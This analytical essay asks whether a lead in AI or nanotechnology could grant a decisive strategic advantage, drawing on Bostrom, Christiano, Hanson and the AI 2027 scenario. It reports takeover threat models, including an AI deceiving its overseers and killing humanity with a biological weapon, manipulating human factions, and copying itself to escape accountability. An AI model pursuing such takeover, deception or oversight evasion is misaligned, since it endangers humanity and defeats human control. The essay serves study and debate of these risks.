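# Whether a technological lead can be decisive, and whether it stops the technology from spreading

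## What a decisive advantage is and what it means for a technology to spread

A technological lead is the head start that one group has over everyone else in making or using a technology. Most leads bring their holders profit or a better army for some years, until others catch up. But some philosophers, AI researchers and strategists think a lead in a powerful enough technology could let its holder dominate the world. They are usually thinking of superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task) or molecular nanotechnology (the proposed use of programmable machines to build products atom by atom).

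Whether a technological lead could let one group dominate the others is a separate question from whether it slows or stops them from getting the technology themselves. A company with a well-kept trade secret can shut out its competitors without ruling anyone, and an empire may subdue peoples who own older models of the same kinds of weapons. The two are still connected, because a group that keeps a technology to itself has longer to turn it into power, and a group with enough power can forbid the technology to others. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the first developer of a superintelligence could forcibly stop every other AI programme and so make its own dominance permanent.

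### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that the holder could be a state, a company or some other actor, and that military force is only one way it could take control of the others. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, finds a close forerunner of the idea in the early Cold War, when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and some senior officers wanted to strike before the Soviet Union caught up.

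Whether an advantage is decisive depends on what rivals have at the time. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, as the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point about AI with a scale of capability levels. There may be no single level at which an actor can dominate everyone below it. An actor at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29.

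World domination also requires much more than an ordinary military edge. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, recalls that the United States was by every measure stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and failed in all three wars to install or keep the government it wanted. He gives a more extreme example in North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants live with stone-age tools and have met attempts at contact with violence. No outside country has imposed its will on them by means it would find morally acceptable. The island is weak evidence about ability, as Mateusz partly concedes, because industrial countries have almost nothing to gain there. The three wars are better evidence, though in them too the stronger side held back much of its force. These cases do show that a state can be much more powerful than its opponent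 and still be unable to impose its will by means, and with losses, that it would accept. The power to destroy is not enough for domination either, because a state that can ruin its enemies does not rule them if they can ruin it in return.

A market monopoly falls even further short of a decisive advantage. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), observes that copying an idea takes time and effort, so the firm that has it first may have an effective monopoly for a while even if it publishes everything. But the firm earns its profits under laws that others enforce, and a government alarmed by its wealth could seize its assets by force.

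### Having the advantage and using it

Bostrom's definition concerns what an actor could do. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (AI Impacts, 2019), by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that a single AI project might gain such an advantage. Kokotajlo sets aside whether the project would use it. The project's members might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or they might try and fail through bad luck.

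The standard historical example is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, describes two ways the United States might have exploited it. The first was to build up its arsenal and threaten, or carry out, a first strike on the Soviet Union. Bertrand Russell at times supported this, and John von Neumann advocated it. The second was to use the monopoly to negotiate a form of world government. The United States tried a version of this in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which would have handed its nuclear capacity to an international agency under the United Nations, but the plan collapsed when Stalin saw that the Western side could outvote him. The monopoly may never have been decisive. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one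 participant objected that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

Pimpale would put willingness back into the definition, because a method that an actor would never use, even in retaliation, can hardly count as an advantage. What is decisive for one actor may therefore not be decisive for another: a terrorist group might accept a germ weapon that killed 99% of humanity, but a democracy would not. Under Pimpale's test, an actor has a decisive advantage if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. The point about will is fair and matters for any forecast of what a particular government would do. But the test makes stopping the spread of technology part of what dominance means, which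 settles by definition a question that needs evidence and that Bostrom's wording leaves open.

### Singletons

A decisive strategic advantage is an ability, and a singleton is a state of the world that might result from using it. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

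The concept of a singleton is much broader than world government. A democratic world republc, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all qualify. A moral code might also qualify if it told its followers to favour one another and they could detect and punish breaches. Once enough people followed it, the others would join out of self-interest. People living under a singleton may be as free and diverse as the citizens of a liberal state. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

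All singletons could solve global coordination problems, for example by preventing arms races, and this is Bostrom's main reason for thinking that a good one might be worth having. A bad one would be dangerous because it would have no neighbours to invade it, outcompete it, take in its emigrants or set it an example, and with good enough surveillance it might last indefinitely. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands to city-states to nations and international bodies. We can infer little about technological leads from this claim about the very long run, since a singleton could form by agreement with nobody ahead. But Bostrom considers a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology one plausible route to a singleton, because the leader could use its superiority to keep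 others from catching up, above all in the technologies on which its security depended.

### Two ways to measure a lead

A technological lead can be measured in time or in capability, and people often confuse the two when arguing about leads. A lead in time ("two years ahead") is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. A lead in capability ("twice as good") is how much more the leader can do, or how many more useful ideas it has, at a given moment. Kokotajlo came to regard confusing the two as the big mistake in his own 2019 argument, and he analyzed the mistake in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

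A lead can grow in capability while shrinking in time. Suppose the follower finds 10 useful ideas a year and the leader holds 30 that the follower lacks, which puts the leader three years ahead. Later the follower finds 100 ideas a year, and the leader's stock of private ideas has grown to 60. The lead has doubled in capability but fallen to 0.6 years, or about seven months, in time.

Which measure of a lead matters for domination is not entirely clear. A large gap in capability presumably wins a war, but the leader also needs enough time to build the weapons and use them before the gap closes. Kokotajlo had assumed that the ability to dominate depends on the lead in time, but replied "Maybe" when a reader suggested that it should depend on the lead in ideas. Kokotajlo also assumed that the time required shrinks as progress speeds up, and guessed that it would be between about four months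 and three years in a fast-moving AI transition.

### What it means for a technology to spread

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from those who first have it to others, by copying, purchase, theft or independent discovery. The word can refer to any of four events, which may be decades apart.

A rival may learn that a technology is possible, which is useful by itself because the rival then knows where to spend its money. According to Mateusz, the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki prompted the Soviet Union, and later other countries, to build their own nuclear arsenals.

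Next, a rival may become able to build the technology, though even a complete set of plans does not guarantee this. Bostrom's paper on openness cites work by economists on "absorptive capacity", the skill firms gain by doing their own research, which lets them keep up with the state of the art. Similarly, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that states could steal the trained parameters of a leading AI model, but add that the thief must also be good enough at using and improving the model.

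A technology also spreads when a country first uses it, which can happen well before the country can build it, since most countries buy their machines from abroad. The economist Diego Comin has measured how long many inventions took to reach different countries. Comin (2016) finds that spindles and steamships were very slow to arrive everywhere, and much slower in non-Western countries than in Western ones, while mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries within a few years of each other.

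Last, a country may use the technology widely. Adoption, in the sense that bears on national power, means putting a technology to use across an economy or an army, and it can lag far behind access. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, looked at two centuries of data and found that the two gaps moved in opposite directions. Poor countries came closer to rich ones in how soon a technology arrived, and fell further behind in how intensively they used it. The authors trace a significant part of the divergence in incomes between countries in the nineteenth century to late arrival, and the divergence in the twentieth to thin use. (Their phrase "adoption lag" covers only the wait for first use.)

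A technology may have spread in one sense but not in another. A company that sells access to an AI model over the internet lets foreigners use it, perhaps very widely, without giving them the means to make one. A government may have a working prototype of a weapon but no units trained to fight with it.

General-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, take especially long to go from first use to wide use. They improve over time, find uses in most sectors, and depend on other inventions. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) gives the example of factory electrification, where the main productivity gains came only after plants had replaced their whole system of power distribution with one in which a separate electric motor drove each machine. If AI is a general-purpose technology, having the best model is the start of a long process of putting it to wide use. Nuclear weapons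 did not have such a wide range of uses, which is one reason to be careful about drawing lessons for AI from them.

### Who the leader is

What a lead makes possible can depend on who holds it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in Katja Grace's reading group that a firm is too small for its lead to be decisive. A team with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times as productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at 10,000 times it would account for only a modest fraction of world output. Another participant replied that a project need not outproduce the world if it can steal from it or gain control of the right small part of it, such as the armies. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the reverse, unless AI capabilities jumped suddenly and unexpectedly. Kokotajlo answers that a firm could use its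 technology to help it capture the American government from within, through lobbying and activism, instead of fighting it.

A major state starts with a larger share of the world's resources than a small group does, and Christiano accepts that a great power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Grace similarly argued that in 1945 the United States might have been able to dominate the world with the bomb, but that any small group inside the country would have found this hard. A bloc of states starts with an even larger share, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed that a coalition of democracies seek such a lead. But a bloc must also hold together, and it has more members that could leak secrets.

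Which of these is most likely to get ahead depends partly on what limits progress. Bostrom's openness paper suggests that one company or a small group could plausibly make a critical discovery in algorithms on its own, but is much less likely to control most of the world's computing power, which is widely distributed. Money can buy computing power and governments can to some extent control it, so if it is the bottleneck, the advantage should go to those who are already rich and powerful.

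The holder of a decisive advantage might also be an AI system that its developers no longer control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that a country gains no decisive advantage from a superintelligence it cannot control. Such a system might also be more willing than a government to use its position. In Dialogue Review's account of Bostrom's reasoning, states seldom risk everything they have for an even chance of doubling it, and their leaders worry about factions on their own side. An AI might have neither reason for restraint. This argument assumes that the AI is designed in a way that makes it a single coherent agent inclined to take large gambles.

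### The main positions

*The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness* (2024) by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the research institute IAPS, present the view that a lead in AI could become decisive. In the IAPS version, automated AI research would widen a small lead until its holder could hold back its rivals. Bostrom thinks a decisive lead is more likely the faster AI passes from human level to far beyond it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone would get far enough ahead, because rivals could copy or steal the leading systems, or sabotage the project before it was finished. Ding and Dafoe, reasoning from electricity and other general-purpose technologies, expect military power to depend more on how widely a country uses AI over a long period than on who has it first.

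## The case that a lead could be decisive

The best-known argument that one AI project could come to dominate the world is in chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom compares the front-runner's lead time over the next project with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff is shorter than the lead, the first project finishes its takeoff before the second begins its own, and for a while only the first has a superintelligence.

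### The lead and the takeoff

Bostrom estimated the usual lead from Cold War weapons and space projects, in which the second country was about one month to five years behind the first. He thinks globalization and better surveillance may shorten such leads, but he doesn't expect them to vanish, because one project will have better staff or find a better idea. A rival that chose a different approach may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely. A participant in Katja Grace's reading group doubted that switching would take that long, because a government that could read the leader's code could run it. Another replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might be written for computers the rival didn't have.

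A fast takeoff, in Bostrom's terms, lasts hours, days or weeks. Two projects are very unlikely to go through one at the same time, because a lead of even a few months is longer than the whole takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts many years or decades, so several projects would probably go through it together, and all could become enormously more capable without any one being far ahead. With a medium takeoff, lasting around a year for example, either outcome is quite possible.

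Bostrom thinks a fast or medium takeoff is more likely than a slow one because AI can help to improve AI. At first, people make most of the improvements. After a point he calls the crossover, the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and each gain makes the next one come sooner.

He illustrates this with a simple model. Let I be the AI's ability and c the constant effort that people put into improving it. Before the AI helps improve itself, its ability grows at the rate dI/dt = cI and doubles every 18 months, roughly in line with the historical improvement of computers and software. Once the AI adds effort in proportion to its own ability, the rate becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. Starting from the crossover, where I equals c, its ability doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. If a rival follows exactly the same path six months later,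 its AI will have grown less than fourfold since its own crossover by the time the leader's has grown a thousandfold.

Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration. Nobody knows how hard it would be to improve an AI that had reached human level, and growth would slow as the system approached physical limits. But the model shows why he thinks a lead can be decisive even when two takeoffs overlap. He compares the projects to two cyclists climbing a steep hill, with the gap between them widening when the leader goes over the top and speeds down the other side.

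In Bostrom's example, the takeoff lasts one year and the leader is six months ahead. An AI needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, while the follower, which started in month 6, reaches the crossover in month 15 and strong superintelligence in month 18. He thinks this would give the leader a decisive advantage, and the chance to disable the competing projects and make its lead permanent.

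Imitation normally helps followers catch up. Bostrom suggests it may stop helping a follower that falls too far behind, because the follower can no longer understand the leader's advances or use them on its older systems. And if an AI ran the leading project itself, competitors would have no disgruntled employees to hire or bribe.

The argument depends heavily on the speed of the takeoff. Grace notes that people who doubt one project will dictate the future often reject the fast takeoff, but don't dispute what would follow from it. She also points out that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from outside the AI, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. The economist Robin Hanson, whom she quotes, worked in AI research for nine years and never saw the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference. He thinks getting many details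 right matters more. If he is right, a project is less likely to leap ahead on a single insight.

### How long an attack would take

In a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein test the comparison between lead and takeoff and conclude that it compares the wrong things. They imagine two power-seeking AI systems that can improve themselves. The first has a reason to disable the second before the second can interfere with its plans, and the second has a reason to prepare a defence. In their model, takeoff ends when an AI acts on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.

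Call the takeoff time T, the first AI's lead L, the time it needs to prepare and carry out an attack A, and the time the second needs to prepare a defence D. The attack comes at time T + A. The defence is ready at time L + T + D. So the first AI wins if

T + A < L + T + D, or more simply A < L + D.

The takeoff time is on both sides and cancels out, so the leader needs an attack that takes less time than its lead plus the time its rival needs to prepare. A takeoff of ten years would give the same result as one of ten days, as long as the other three times stayed the same.

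Small changes in these times can reverse the result. If the lead averages 60 days, an attack 6 and a defence 3, each varying by a few days, one AI almost certainly eliminates the other. If the lead averages 15 days, an attack 30 and a defence still 3, the chance of that falls to about 0.3%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider someone who is fairly confident that leads will last months and that attacks and defences will take days. The probabilities they use to represent this view give at least a 92% chance of a single winner.

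They apply the same reasoning to Bostrom's year-long takeoff and conclude, contrary to him, that it doesn't matter whether progress speeds up towards the end. This conclusion assumes that takeoff takes equally long for both systems and that a finished defence works however much stronger the attacker is. As they acknowledge, the shape of the takeoff matters again if relative ability affects who wins. That seems more realistic, since a thousandfold advantage ought to help against most defences. So their model doesn't refute Bostrom's example, but it does show that his comparison of lead and takeoff leaves out how long the leader would need to turn its superintelligence into control over the others.

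A cyberattack might take little time. If attacker and defender each have the resources to find one flaw in the defender's software, the defender is safe only if both find the same one. With more resources, the defender may gain the advantage, because finding and repairing nearly every flaw leaves little to attack. An attack that required new factories and armies would take longer and would also have to overcome human governments. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a conflict between AI and humanity would resemble a conventional war, which their model doesn't describe well.

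Attacking is also harder when there are more than two systems, because the attacker must beat every rival before that rival has a defence, and must divide its resources among them. A system that isn't sure it is ahead has more reason to work on defence, since a stronger one may already be preparing to attack it.

A lead might be decisive even without a fast takeoff. Kaj Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* gives the example of an AI that is only moderately good at logistics and production, but better at making biological weapons than we are at defending against them. Such an AI could still overwhelm human society. It would need to be able to rebuild afterwards, because defeating humanity would cut off its electricity if it depended on human-run power stations. Kokotajlo likewise argued in AI Impacts that a takeoff lasting years could leave one project with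 a decisive advantage.

### Why an AI might use an advantage that people would not

Bostrom gives several reasons why a human organization with a decisive advantage might not use it. States seldom gamble everything they have, because extra resources usually matter less to people the more they already own. Many organizations also settle for what is good enough, or refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit. And leaders can't be confident about the result of a takeover, since even successful revolutions often fail to produce what their leaders promised.

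Conspirators also have to worry about each other. Bostrom imagines a group of 100 people in which 60 could seize power and exclude the rest. Then 35 of the 60 could exclude the other 25, and 20 of the 35 could exclude the other 15. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to defend the existing rules, because almost everyone risks being excluded.

An AI might have none of these reasons to hold back. It might value the millionth unit of a resource as much as the first, have no rules against seizing power, and predict the results of a takeover better than people can. If it were a single agent, it would have no factions. Bostrom therefore thinks a superintelligence with a large enough advantage would be more likely than a human group to use it to form a singleton.

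Whether a real system would be like this depends on how people build and deploy it. For example, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend that developers give it goals it could fully satisfy with limited resources, as one way to make attacking less attractive. Even a very capable AI might not act as one agent. Grace observes that if different people controlled different copies of an AI, the copies could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage. She thinks this is the usual outcome with new technologies.

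But AI could also weaken the reasons for restraint among humans. Conquest would be much easier if a country could safely disarm all the others at the press of a button, or persuade their populations to give up their arms. Bostrom thinks such superiority would make a first strike far more tempting than it was during the American nuclear monopoly. Internal factions might also become less of a problem. Aschenbrenner warns in Situational Awareness that a dictator could command robot soldiers and police programmed to obey perfectly, and would no longer need to fear a coup.

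### Decades of military research in a few years

Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument is about states. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones. A country that put them to work on weapons might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a lead of two or three years in superintelligence would become a lead of 20 or 30 years in weapons.

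Situational Awareness uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive a technological lead can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. According to the paper, an attacker would normally want three to five times as many troops as an entrenched defender, but the American-led coalition had at best about as many troops, tanks and guns as Iraq. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours.

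| | Coalition | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 292 | 20,000 to 50,000 |
| Tanks lost | 31 | more than 3,000 |

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq lost about 100 tanks for each one the coalition lost. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, better reconnaissance, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. Iraq could understand all of this technology, and he concludes that a decisive military advantage doesn't require anything miraculous.

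Technology surely explains a good deal of this, but the coalition had other advantages. Its crews were much better trained, and it had months to assemble its forces without interference. It bombed the Iraqis for more than five weeks before the ground attack, then fought them in open desert with little cover. These causes aren't independent, since better aircraft made the bombing more effective. A single war in which one side had nearly every advantage can't show how much each contributed.

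The war is also an imperfect model for a lead in research. By 1991 the United States had manufactured its new weapons in large numbers and trained its troops to use them, which takes much longer than designing them. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories could multiply quickly and produce billions of drones. He adds that if progress were very rapid, a lead of only months could be decisive, because the first superintelligences might be enough by themselves, for instance by shutting down an enemy's forces through hacking. He expects the advantage to hold even against countries with nuclear weapons, which Iraq didn't have.

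The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power, so even this complete victory fell far short of domination. The coalition had chosen limited aims, so the war doesn't show that it couldn't have done more. But the war is evidence about winning battles, and Aschenbrenner needs a further argument to show that a lead would bring lasting control of a rival state.

### AI 2027 and later versions

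AI 2027 (2025), a detailed fictional forecast by Kokotajlo and others, combines Bostrom's feedback loop with Aschenbrenner's rivalry between states. In it, an American company called OpenBrain automates its own research. China steals one of the company's models in early 2027. But China has only 10% of the world's computing power, against OpenBrain's 20%, and progresses at about half the speed. By August 2027 China is two months behind. Its AIs make its research 10 times faster, while the American AIs make American research 25 times faster. At that speed, two months equal about four years of ordinary progress. American officials wonder whether a six-month lead would be enough to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless".

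AI 2027 concludes that the leading country will by default gain a decisive technological and military advantage, and that the race will therefore end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". The scenario has two endings, and the United States doesn't conquer China in either. If OpenBrain, the leading American AI company, keeps racing, its AI deceives the people in charge, waits until it has enough robots, and kills everyone with a biological weapon. If OpenBrain slows down and makes its AI safe, a small committee of company leaders and officials gains power over humanity's future, and China's weaker AI cooperates in return for some resources in deep space. The lead matters a great deal in both endings, but a government that wins the race may not end up with the power.

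In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, says he thinks superintelligence would be decisive in the same sense as nuclear weapons when only one side has them. Whoever got it first would have a strong incentive to use it at once, and whoever was about to come second a strong incentive to do something drastic beforehand, such as bombing data centres. He doesn't expect freely available models to limit the leader's power, because in the scenario they are a year or two behind the best private ones, and the whole intelligence explosion (the feedback loop in which AI improves AI research) takes only a year or two.

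Alexander is less sure how quickly a superintelligence could transform industry, which affects how long an attack would take. In the Second World War, Ford's Willow Run factory was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government asked for it. According to the scenario, superintelligences could convert industry on a comparable scale in one year, but Alexander says he is sceptical. If it took three years, a leader relying on new factories would need a much longer lead than one that could win by hacking alone.

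The authors have since moved some of their dates later. In July 2025 they delayed their median forecast for an AI that could outperform the best human programmers by about a year and a half. This weakens the forecast for 2027, but the argument about leads would be the same in a later year. The idea of a rapid takeoff has also reached a wider audience. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, a November article for the military news site Defense One, that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, with AI already speeding up research.

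American leaders have adopted a simpler version of this argument. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes President Trump telling a reporter in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI wins". It also describes an executive order that compares the American AI effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The research organization RAND is more cautious. According to Clark's *Import AI 473* (2026), it advises the United States to seek an advantage but keep its options open, because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown.

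These political versions tend not to explain how a better model would give a country power over others. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes this objection to Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead. He asks which abilities the leader must be ahead in, by how much and for how long, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics wouldn't count. Bostrom and Aschenbrenner have an answer, which is that a superintelligence could rapidly improve most of these things. This answer applies only if the lead comes during or after an intelligence explosion.

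Someone can also believe that a lead would be decisive and not want anyone to have one. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries.

### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru look like cases in which a small group with better technology overthrew an empire. A participant in Grace's reading group argued that a few hundred men under Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztecs, a few hundred under Francisco Pizarro defeated the Incas, and since it happened twice, it probably wasn't a fluke.

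Others in the group replied that the Spaniards had a lot of help. They brought diseases to which they were largely immune and the local people were not. They took rulers hostage, and many local people who resented the empires joined them, mistakenly expecting to keep a privileged position afterwards. In Mexico, the city-state of Tlaxcala supplied many thousands of fighters, and smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520, before its final siege. Pizarro arrived in Peru at the end of a civil war. Both commanders also received Spanish reinforcements to add to their first few hundred men.

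Kokotajlo, who later became lead author of AI 2027, answered that an AI could have allies too. A takeover might look like a world war between human factions rather than robots fighting humans, with an AI advising one faction or manipulating events behind the scenes, and somehow ending up in charge. So he still thinks it fair to say that a few hundred Spaniards conquered empires of millions.

The Spanish conquests are a good reply to the claim that a would-be conqueror must be stronger than everyone else combined. The Spaniards weren't, and an AI wouldn't have to be. Bostrom's definition also allows for this, since it covers "technological and other advantages". But the outcome then depends on much more than technology. The leader needs divided opponents, and allies who don't realize until too late that they will be ruled as well. People who have read about the conquests, or about AI takeovers,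 might be harder to fool. Rivals with AIs only a few months behind could also look for allies.

Disease fits the comparison less well, because the Spaniards spread it by accident and it would have killed people even if they had carried no steel or guns. An AI could make a germ weapon deliberately, as in Sotala's example, but that advantage would differ from the one steel and horses gave Cortés.

We also learn little about the odds from two successes unless we count the failures. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with the same kinds of weapons and led about 300 men inland. Hunger, disease, shipwreck and attacks by local people killed nearly all of them, and only four are known to have reached Mexico.

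## The case that rivals would catch up first

In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's reading group, Paul Christiano argued against a decisive lead by observing that new technologies typically spread through the whole world, or in wartime stay within one country or alliance. Unless a better technology makes up for the difference in size, a small group that has it still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, and larger groups overtake it. Anyone who expects AI to turn out differently has to explain what is unusual about AI.

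The case rests on four premises: that large jumps in ability are rare, that many projects contribute to progress, that innovators gain more by selling their innovations than by hoarding them, and that weaker parties combine against a leader. Robin Hanson defended a similar position in 2008, in a long debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### Small steps by many people

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) is about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it took over the world before anyone reacted. Hanson imagines a company, UberTool, that makes tools for making better tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to let it enter and dominate most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

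The nearest real case Hanson knows is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would speed up the making of further tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubts that a few more key insights would have saved the team, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

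Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart failed because his tools did too little to improve the people using them, whereas an AI could redesign itself. One team is weak evidence either way, and Engelbart never suggested that his would take over the world. But he understood the most powerful invention of his century years before most people did, and that gave his team no lasting lead.

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces Hanson's later version of the argument. Within days to months, a small team's AI would have to become better than the entire rest of the world, other AIs included, at some mixture of stealing resources and improving itself. Hanson compares this to the plot of a comic book and gives 15 reasons to doubt it. For example, he says progress in algorithms seems to follow progress in hardware, and a few geniuses don't account for most research progress.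 One reader complained that the studies Hanson cites are weaker than his wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson's forecast that, after a transition of roughly a decade, the world economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. But he expects the whole economy to go through this transition, since single innovations are typically tiny by comparison.

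He also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded copies of human brains, which the rapid progress of machine learning has made less likely. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* therefore treats Christiano as the main defender of gradual progress since then. Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already transform economies and armies. Other powers would then have AI nearly as good when the first superintelligence appeared. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* reconstructs the argument this way: the runners-up could fight back fairly effectively and would soon reach the level the leader had when the fight began, even if the leader had advanced further by then.

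Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, meaning that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That would still be very fast by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. He gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Responding to the essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first but denies that it must have nearly as much effect. He cites the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which contained little new technology and still broke the trend in Go ability. He also argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10% of our effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI companies will try to make every version of their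 systems as useful as possible. Yudkowsky doubts that the early versions would have much effect, because regulators would hold them back.

His examples show that a small technical difference can matter a great deal, but they give less support to the idea that one project would stay ahead. If everyone else's systems lack only a small piece, a rival might soon steal it or find it independently, so the leader would have to keep the secret and act quickly.

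### The 10,000-fold calculation

Christiano estimated in the reading group that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. In 2014, when he wrote, world output was about $80 trillion a year and world military spending about $1.8 trillion.

| Rise in productivity | Value of the team's work | Compared with the world in 2014 |
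|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | $1 trillion | a little over half of military spending |
| 10,000-fold | $10 trillion | one-eighth of total output |
| 80,000-fold | $80 trillion | all of it |

So 10,000-fold is a generous figure. It also assumes that the team could expand its work this much without driving down the price, and that everyone else made no progress in the meantime. Hanson gets an even larger number by counting people. The world has roughly ten billion people, so an AI would need about ten billion times one person's capacity to take it over, and it would start with less than one person's.

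We can't conclude much from the size of these numbers without knowing how growth would happen. In Bostrom's simple model of an AI that improves itself, a 1,000-fold gain in ability grows past 10,000-fold in less than a day. That might not bring an equal gain in useful work, but someone who already expects an intelligence explosion won't find 10,000 an impossible number. The calculation is strongest against the view that an ordinary technical lead would be enough.

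The participant who suggested stealing from the world, or gaining control of its armies, thought the requirement was too strong anyway. To win by theft, a project would have to steal more each year than the world economy grew by, or more than $2 trillion in 2014. An AI might take over a company by acquiring its signature, bank account and online presence, or create altered copies of itself so that nobody could hold it responsible for their actions. It might also imitate the Italian mafia, which runs legitimate businesses, controls part of the police and disrupts the rest.

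Christiano replied that this works only for a project better at theft than the rest of the world. He thinks AI looks more suited to productive work than to war, which needs large investments in personnel and equipment. A sophisticated AI might have done reasonably well in an all-out conflict in 2014, because the world was completely unprepared. He would be surprised if that were still true once human-level AI looked close.

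This reply depends on governments acting on their warning, and Yudkowsky doubts they would. He points out that during the Covid pandemic, rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the vaccines they needed for themselves. Militaries may take a threat to their own systems more seriously than governments took other countries' need for vaccines, but it isn't safe to assume they will close every gap in time.

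Christiano does describe one way a small company might suddenly become dominant. If AI research abruptly went from a small part of the economy to the most valuable part, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% because its assets had risen in value. That is a 9,000-fold increase, close to the figure in his calculation. But the change would have to surprise everyone else. If investors saw it coming, they would fund AI research beforehand, and the company would have more competition.

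### Selling or hoarding

A technology is usually more useful the more widely its owner can deploy it, so Christiano expects a small group to sell or lease what it has. Grace gives the example of a lone inventor of writing, who might well have seen it as a way to speed up all later invention but would probably have been wrong to hoard it in an attempt to seize power alone. In war, a seller also risks strengthening the enemy, but Christiano still expects allies to share technology until there are at most a handful of competing factions.

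Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a project could hoard its ideas and build a lead. Christiano answered that companies let others use their inventions because the payments finance more inventions, so a company that refuses will fall behind competitors that don't. If its secret technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it could take over the world just by selling products. Kokotajlo thought that governments would tax, nationalize or copy such a company first. He also noted that the AI company DeepMind had gone years without a profit while its parent company covered losses of around a billion dollars a year.

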